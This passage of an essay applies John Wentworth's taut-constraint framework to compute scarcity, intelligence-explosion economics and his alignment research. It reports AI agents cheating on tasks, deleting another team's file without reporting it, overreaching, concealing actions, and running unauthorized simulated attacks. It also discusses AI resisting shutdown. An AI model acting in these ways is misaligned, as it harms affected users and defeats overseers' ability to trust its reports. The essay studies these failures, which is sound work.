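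Scientists' own use of AI shows a similar divide. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (Hermle, Jones, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) classified 207,000 research sessions and combined them with an economic model. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with current AI and rises at most 15 to 16 times if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. These scenarios rest on assumptions, and the social science trial is a reason to doubt that even the doubling will happen quickly.

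The evidence supports Wentworth's general rule better than his specific forecast. The bottleneck did move, but in experimental fields it moved back towards data, specifically data that only new experiments can provide. The bet about Alzheimer's concerns what is possible in principle, so no backlog can refute it. But even if someone found a cure in the existing databases, doctors would want a clinical trial before using it, and that would require new data.

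### The exercise on computing power

Wentworth leaves readers to apply the procedure to computing power. Over most of the computer age, computing became so cheap that programmers stopped economizing on it, and their own time became the expensive input. Most laptops still sit idle for much of the day. But the sanity check across industries fails here because computing for AI is scarce, so "computing power" is too broad a category, just as "capital" was.

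Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, puts growth in 2023 at roughly 6-fold. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, rose 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power now supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

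A constraint can stay taut while supply grows and prices fall, as long as buyers would gain from having more. Computing is getting cheaper per unit. According to Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 chip offered about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the older H100 and H200. But buyers are responding by spending more, so they clearly think more computing would benefit them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as outstripping supply, at tens of thousands of dollars a chip.

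Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process and produce, appears to be growing much faster than supply. If so, low-value uses should drop out and chips should go to whoever earns the most from them. According to Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, those two companies can outbid everyone else because they make more money from computing power. The investment firm Apollo has reported signs that low-value uses are dropping out. Its *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited* argues from slower growth in spending that demand for computing may be unlimited only when computing is effectively free. That is true of most inputs, and it means that the shadow price falls as supply grows, though the constraint can still be taut today.

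A few months earlier, Apollo's *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026) had attributed the shortage of computing power to scarce chips, rising memory prices, fully booked factories at the chipmaker TSMC, and too little electrical power. Apollo is an investment firm and not a neutral source, but its list suggests that scarce computing power is an intermediate cause with several other shortages behind it. If they all limit computing power at once, easing only one achieves little, as with the 400 sheep.

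### Can AI researchers make up for scarce chips?

Step 4 asks what becomes taut next. In AI research, the two main inputs are the labour of researchers and the computing power for their experiments. AI agents are making research labour abundant, so the framework predicts that computing power for experiments will become more valuable. How much more depends on whether labour can replace it, and economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for research output Y is

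Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, both relative to their present amounts, so Y starts at 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(KL). The equal weights are only for illustration. The table shows how Y changes as L grows and K stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
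| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | about 330 | no ceiling |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs, is near zero, research is like bookmaking, where more copyists can't make up for a shortage of parchment. If one input keeps growing while the other stays fixed, output approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)) when σ is below 1 and has no ceiling when σ is 1 or higher.

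Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model gave about 2.6, which implies that labour and computing power are good substitutes. Their other model allowed for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems, in effect counting how many experiments a lab could run at that scale. It gave an estimate close to zero. The data from these four companies can support either the top or the bottom row of the table, depending on whether useful experiments have to be large.

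There is evidence on each side of that question. Gundlach and colleagues, in "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (2025), attributed most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to improvements that raise efficiency much more in large models than in small ones. A lab that could run only small experiments might underrate such improvements. But Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that algorithms kept improving even though labs could not keep increasing the number of experiments they ran near full scale, because their largest models grew along with their supply of chips.

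If labour and computing power are complements, and a lab multiplies its AI researchers without adding chips, the researchers will soon be queuing to run experiments. The supply of chips will then limit progress, and labs will spend their money on hardware. If labour can substitute for computing power, software progress will accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips, because abundant researchers will design experiments that need less computing power and learn more from each one. In the extreme case, this leads to a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors without new hardware.

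It's hard to tell from recent experience which of these predictions is right, since labs have been adding chips and AI labour at the same time. In the table, ten times the labour gives an output of 2.7 if σ is 0.8 and 4.6 if σ is 2.6, a gap that errors in measuring research output could hide. With a thousand times the labour, the outputs differ by a factor of 40. AI researchers also run on chips, so a lab has to divide its computing power between them and their experiments.

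Wentworth's framework cannot settle this dispute, because it treats inventions as coming from outside the model. In the optimization problem, a new technology changes how much of each input a plan needs, but nothing connects this year's output to next year's inventions. Wentworth conceded in a LessWrong comment that while constraints represent well how technology affects production, it isn't clear how production feeds back into further technology. Research that cuts the use of some input by 10% is easy to include. Sudden jumps are harder. Wentworth suspected that they involve an underlying limit on a whole class of technologies, so a model of them would need constraints on the constraints. He also left open how much progress a given amount of research spending produces, and how quickly the returns diminish.

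## How the idea enters Wentworth's alignment work

Wentworth's account of AI alignment also starts from computing power and data. In *Alignment as Translation*, a LessWrong post from March 2020, he treats both as constraints that are becoming slack and asks what will limit people once both are nearly free. A 2022 post instead uses taut and slack constraints to explain how people make plans and what sort of planning might arise inside a trained AI system.

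### What a machine that knows everything would still need

Wentworth takes the trend to its limit. With unlimited computing power and information, software would have a perfect model of the physical world and could answer any question about its molecules. But someone would still have to tell it what they want, and people can rarely describe that in terms of molecules. The model would contain every atom of every cat, but nothing in it would identify those atoms as a cat or connect them with the sound of the word. The taut constraint would then be the interface, the same resource that makes lawyers and programmers well paid today. Wentworth considers translating between human concepts and the machine's model the central problem of alignment.

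Wentworth compares turning what someone wants into steps a computer can follow with translating English into Korean. Programmers currently do this by hand, and Python has no built-in notion of an oak tree. Better programming languages would help as a dictionary helps a translator, but the hard part is writing the dictionary entry for "oak tree", and anyone who could do that could probably automate the rest.

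Another approach is to teach by example, as most machine learning does. An English speaker points at trees and says "tree", but the Korean speakers don't know that this is a language lesson. Any set of examples fits many different rules, so what they learn depends on how they fill in the gaps. Software also has to fill in the gaps, and how it does so amounts to a specification of how to translate. There is no reason to expect that specification to match what people mean by a good translation. Different people do divide the world into similar objects, so Wentworth thinks some designs would get this right, but he doubts that more data alone would produce one.

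Rewards have a similar problem. Someone could pay the Korean speakers whenever they happen to translate a sentence correctly, but the payer needs a way to recognize a correct translation. Wentworth considers having one group translate into Korean and another translate back, and paying both if the result matches the original. But the two groups would also be paid in full if they passed the English along unchanged.

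That leaves having the AI do the translating. People would need to translate only one instruction for it, the equivalent of "please learn this language", and it could learn the rest from examples. This is a much smaller problem than translating everything, but the AI can't help with it, because until it understands that instruction it can't tell that anyone wants a translation.

### Would an AI share human concepts?

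One reader questioned the assumption that an AI would think in molecules, since people model the world at many levels at once and a machine might do the same. Wentworth agreed that systems with limited computing power and information will often learn such models. But he said this makes translation easier only if the machine's concepts resemble human ones, and that the only reason to expect a resemblance is that the physical world favours certain concepts.

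By this reasoning, the scarcity of computing power helps alignment. A machine that can't track every molecule has to summarize, and it may summarize as people do. Wentworth has since worked mainly on the conjecture that it will, which he calls natural abstraction. His standard example, repeated in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time any observer, human or superintelligent, can predict the gas's behaviour only from its energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. A reader of the update objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human mind, in which case the gas is a poor guide to the concepts that matter most for alignment.

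### The last 5% of problems

The longest debate under the 2020 post was with Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah thought that if bad translation were the main danger, people could turn the machine off when it started doing something strange. Shah guessed that two natural precautions, an undo button and an AI that acts slowly, would eliminate about 95% of the problem. They would not be enough against an AI that pursued a goal of its own, since it might stop people from pressing the button.

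Wentworth answered that a system can be dangerous without having goals, as a missile silo with confusing controls is. It only has to be able to make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop them. Keeping a system slow means giving a human time to check each action, which is expensive, so faster systems would win customers. "Reversible" is also a human concept that someone has to translate. Above all, he expected most of the value and most of the risk to lie in the last 5% of problems. Solving the other 95% might yield less than 10% of the economic value, perhaps less than 1%, and the remaining failures would be the rare ones that testing misses.

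An AI that gets each step of a job right 95% of the time can still be of little use. Suppose the job has 50 steps and is worthless unless every step is right. The chance of success is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 99% per step, it is about 61%.

Shah replied that people could iterate, using the first system to help design a better one that solved 99% of the problem, and so on. Wentworth thought a product with 10% of the value was more likely to get them to 96%, which would yield perhaps 15% of the value and then get them to 96.5%. (In the 50-step example, these two levels succeed about 13% and 17% of the time.) Improvements this small might never add up to a solution. He also argued that cleverer use of a dictionary that is 95% accurate can't reveal which entries are wrong, so people need another source of truth. Shah thought they could get it by trying things and seeing whether the system did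 what they wanted. Wentworth replied that a bad translation usually produces the expected result and fails only in rare cases, so trials seldom expose it. Shah's intuition was that iteration would work, but he admitted he had no good argument for it. Wentworth thought it was worth trying but not worth relying on heavily.

### How the forecast has fared

Wentworth was too pessimistic about examples. People now give language models instructions in ordinary English, and a model can answer questions about oak trees without being told what an oak tree is. Developers achieved this mainly with examples and rewards, the two methods he thought insufficient. In his defence, the examples were mostly human writing, which already divides the world up in human ways, so people had already done much of the translation. AI also hasn't reached the limit he described, because computing power is still scarce.

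His argument about rewards has held up better. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

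Such an agent may not have misunderstood anything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, limited to cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. When the catalogue listed 44 incidents, METR described 25 of them as involving both overreach and deception. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. An agent that conceals what it did probably has some representation of what the user wanted.

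The problem has two parts, which the Korean analogy doesn't separate. Developers have largely managed to get human concepts into the machine, but they have been less successful at making those concepts govern what it does. For that they still depend on rewards, which someone has to specify. Even so, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that a developer's choices make a large difference, which is more encouraging than one would expect from Wentworth's argument.

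Whether 0.8% is good enough depends on the dispute about the last 5%. If that rate carried over to real work, a company that gave its agents 1,000 tasks a day would have about eight cases of cheating a day, and the harm would depend on what the agents could access. A low average can also hide bad behaviour in unusual situations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of an earlier model in the same family as the best performer. With its cybersecurity safeguards turned off, the earlier model carried out unauthorized attacks in simulated exercises more often than older OpenAI models did.

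### Planning from the tightest limit

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, from August 2022, Wentworth asks how people can solve so many different kinds of problem. His answer begins with a grocery shopper who has a full calendar. Free time is scarce, so the shopper looks for a gap in the calendar first. The frozen food has to go straight home, which favours a gap at the end of the day. There are a dozen shops, and one will be near wherever the shopper is, so the shopper can pick one afterwards, close to whatever comes before or after the gap. Many people picture the search for a plan differently, as "babble and prune", which means generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones.

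Suppose someone has to choose one of 12 shops and one of 40 possible times, and 3 of the times are free. There are 480 combinations, and checking the calendar first eliminates 444 of them. Choosing a shop first would leave 40 times to check, and the shop might turn out to be in the wrong part of town.

Wentworth calls the calendar taut and the location slack, though he uses the words a little more loosely than in the scriptorium example. Once the calendar has one convenient gap, a second may not help the shopper, so the shadow price of time can be zero even though the calendar rules out most plans. A planner needs to know which limit eliminates the most options, and this is often but not always the limit most valuable to loosen.

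The general method is problem relaxation. The planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the answer as a guide while adding the constraints back. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest route a straight line to the exit. The length of that line is a useful guide because the real route can't be shorter.

For example, suppose someone has partly explored two corridors. The first has taken 3 metres so far and ends 10 metres from the exit in a straight line, so any route that continues from there is at least 13 metres long. The second has taken 5 metres and ends 6 metres from the exit, for a minimum of 11. The searcher tries the second corridor first. If they reach the exit after 12 metres in total, they don't need to explore the first any further. This is how A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, avoids examining most of a map. The Lagrangian similarly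 replaces hard limits with an easier problem whose answer bounds the real one.

A planner can also search for the constraints themselves. In *Mazes and Duality*, a short talk from June 2020, Wentworth draws a line along the walls from one side of a maze to the other, jumping as few gaps as possible. Anyone crossing the maze must go through one of those gaps, whatever their start and end points, so a single barrier helps with many journeys. Finding the barrier is itself a maze problem, in which the walls are the path and open routes block the way. A rough route through the maze helps solve it by showing where a barrier must have a gap. A listener pointed out that this can't beat ordinary search in the worst case. Wentworth replied that real problems have far more dimensions than a maze, while each of their constraints usually involves only a few variables, such as one part of a bridge and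 the part next to it. That often makes the constraints easier to search than the solutions.

### From shared constraints to a replaceable goal

Someone short of time should start with the calendar not only when shopping but also when planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema. Straight-line distance is likewise useful for most road trips, wherever they begin and end. Wentworth explains that an environment has stable constraints, including the laws of physics, the legal system and a person's time and money, and that the same few tend to limit most goals. Rules of thumb that come from relaxing those constraints therefore depend heavily on the environment and only slightly on the goal. For example, the calendar would be a poor place to start for someone with abundant time.

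He then argues that AI training tends to favour compact solutions, and that a system facing many different problems can save space by using one general search procedure with a shared stock of heuristics, instead of a separate procedure for each problem. Search also breaks problems into smaller ones. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder may first look for a way from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different destination. The destination therefore has to be an input that the procedure can change. If a trained network contains such a procedure, people might be able to find where it stores its goal and replace it, which Wentworth calls "retargeting the search". They would still have to express the new goal in the network's own concepts, which is the translation problem again.

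Some readers disputed the claim about compactness. One argued that standard training methods favour small weights, not short programs. The same reader doubted that GPT-3 had much redundancy, because compressing it more than about twofold seemed to ruin its performance. That evidence now looks weak, because models with a few billion parameters have since outperformed GPT-3, which had 175 billion, although the newer models learned from far more text. The reader also noted that the argument from subproblems fits networks with internal loops better than transformers, the design behind today's language models, which process each token in a fixed number of layers.

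### Search or lookup?

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, presents a rival picture in which a language model is a vast collection of short computations, and quick recognition selects which ones to run. They fit together because each can work on the output of the others. This would explain why models attempting a hard problem often seem to try one strategy after another without learning much from the failures, and why their misbehaviour tends to be opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan. If this picture is right, there is no single goal to replace, and alignment would consist of finding and weakening the bad circuits. The post's "extremely speculative" guess is that there might be fewer than a quadrillion of them in a model with a trillion parameters.

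The argument depends partly on how little information a model passes from one step to the next. Each token carries only about ten bits, which is very little for a search that has to track many possibilities. Readers objected that a transformer also has access to its internal states at earlier tokens, which hold far more. Another objection was that human thoughts may come from equally crude mechanisms and still add up to good planning. The post concedes that long written chains of thought allow much more step-by-step computation and might make the question moot.

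Experiments that examine networks' internal states support something between the two pictures. In "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied a network that chooses a move without an external search program. In positions with one clearly best line of play, the researchers could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy. That is hard to explain by pure lookup, though two turns is a short plan and chess is a narrow domain.

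Wentworth's hypothesis predicts more specifically that changing the goal inside a network should change the plan to match. Anthropic researchers saw this on a small scale in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025). Their model chose a rhyming word before it began a line of verse, and when they swapped in a different word, it often wrote a line that led up to the new one. Mini and colleagues tested a network that solves mazes in "Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" (2023). They found eleven internal channels that tracked the goal's location. Altering these only partly controlled where the network went, because it stored its goals redundantly and in several places. Retargeting would be much easier with a single place to edit, but these experiments did not find one.

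An agent built on a language model meets Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search in one sense, since it accepts almost any goal stated in words and returns a plan. Much of that search may happen in the written chain of thought, where people can read it. But users already replace the goal in the instructions, and the agents in Gray Swan's tests sometimes cheated anyway.

### Choosing research by bottleneck

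Wentworth says he also chooses what to work on by looking for constraints. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he describes imagining many routes to aligned AI and aiming at "robust bottlenecks", the subproblems that hold back most of them, because these probably also hold back the routes he hasn't thought of. He chose natural abstraction partly because retargeting a search requires knowing which structures in a network correspond to which human concepts. *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress* (2025) explains the reasoning with a parable about friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. While one friend works out the main route, most of the others waste their time on stretches of road that the car will never use. Another friend notices that only a couple of easy passes lead through the mountains north of Los Angeles, and plans the way from each to the hotel. The passes are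 like the gaps in the maze's barrier.

Ryan Greenblatt objected that many fields advance through small, largely independent improvements, with no central bottleneck. Wentworth replied that this happens only after someone has solved the central problem, which he thinks nobody has done for alignment. The 2025 update still names natural abstraction as the most robust bottleneck, but this choice is harder to check than the hypothesis about China, because a shortage of capital should show up in interest rates and no market prices a theory of abstraction. One reader of the update thought that several years of work had brought little progress on natural abstraction, which could mean that the constraint is very taut or that it is the wrong one.
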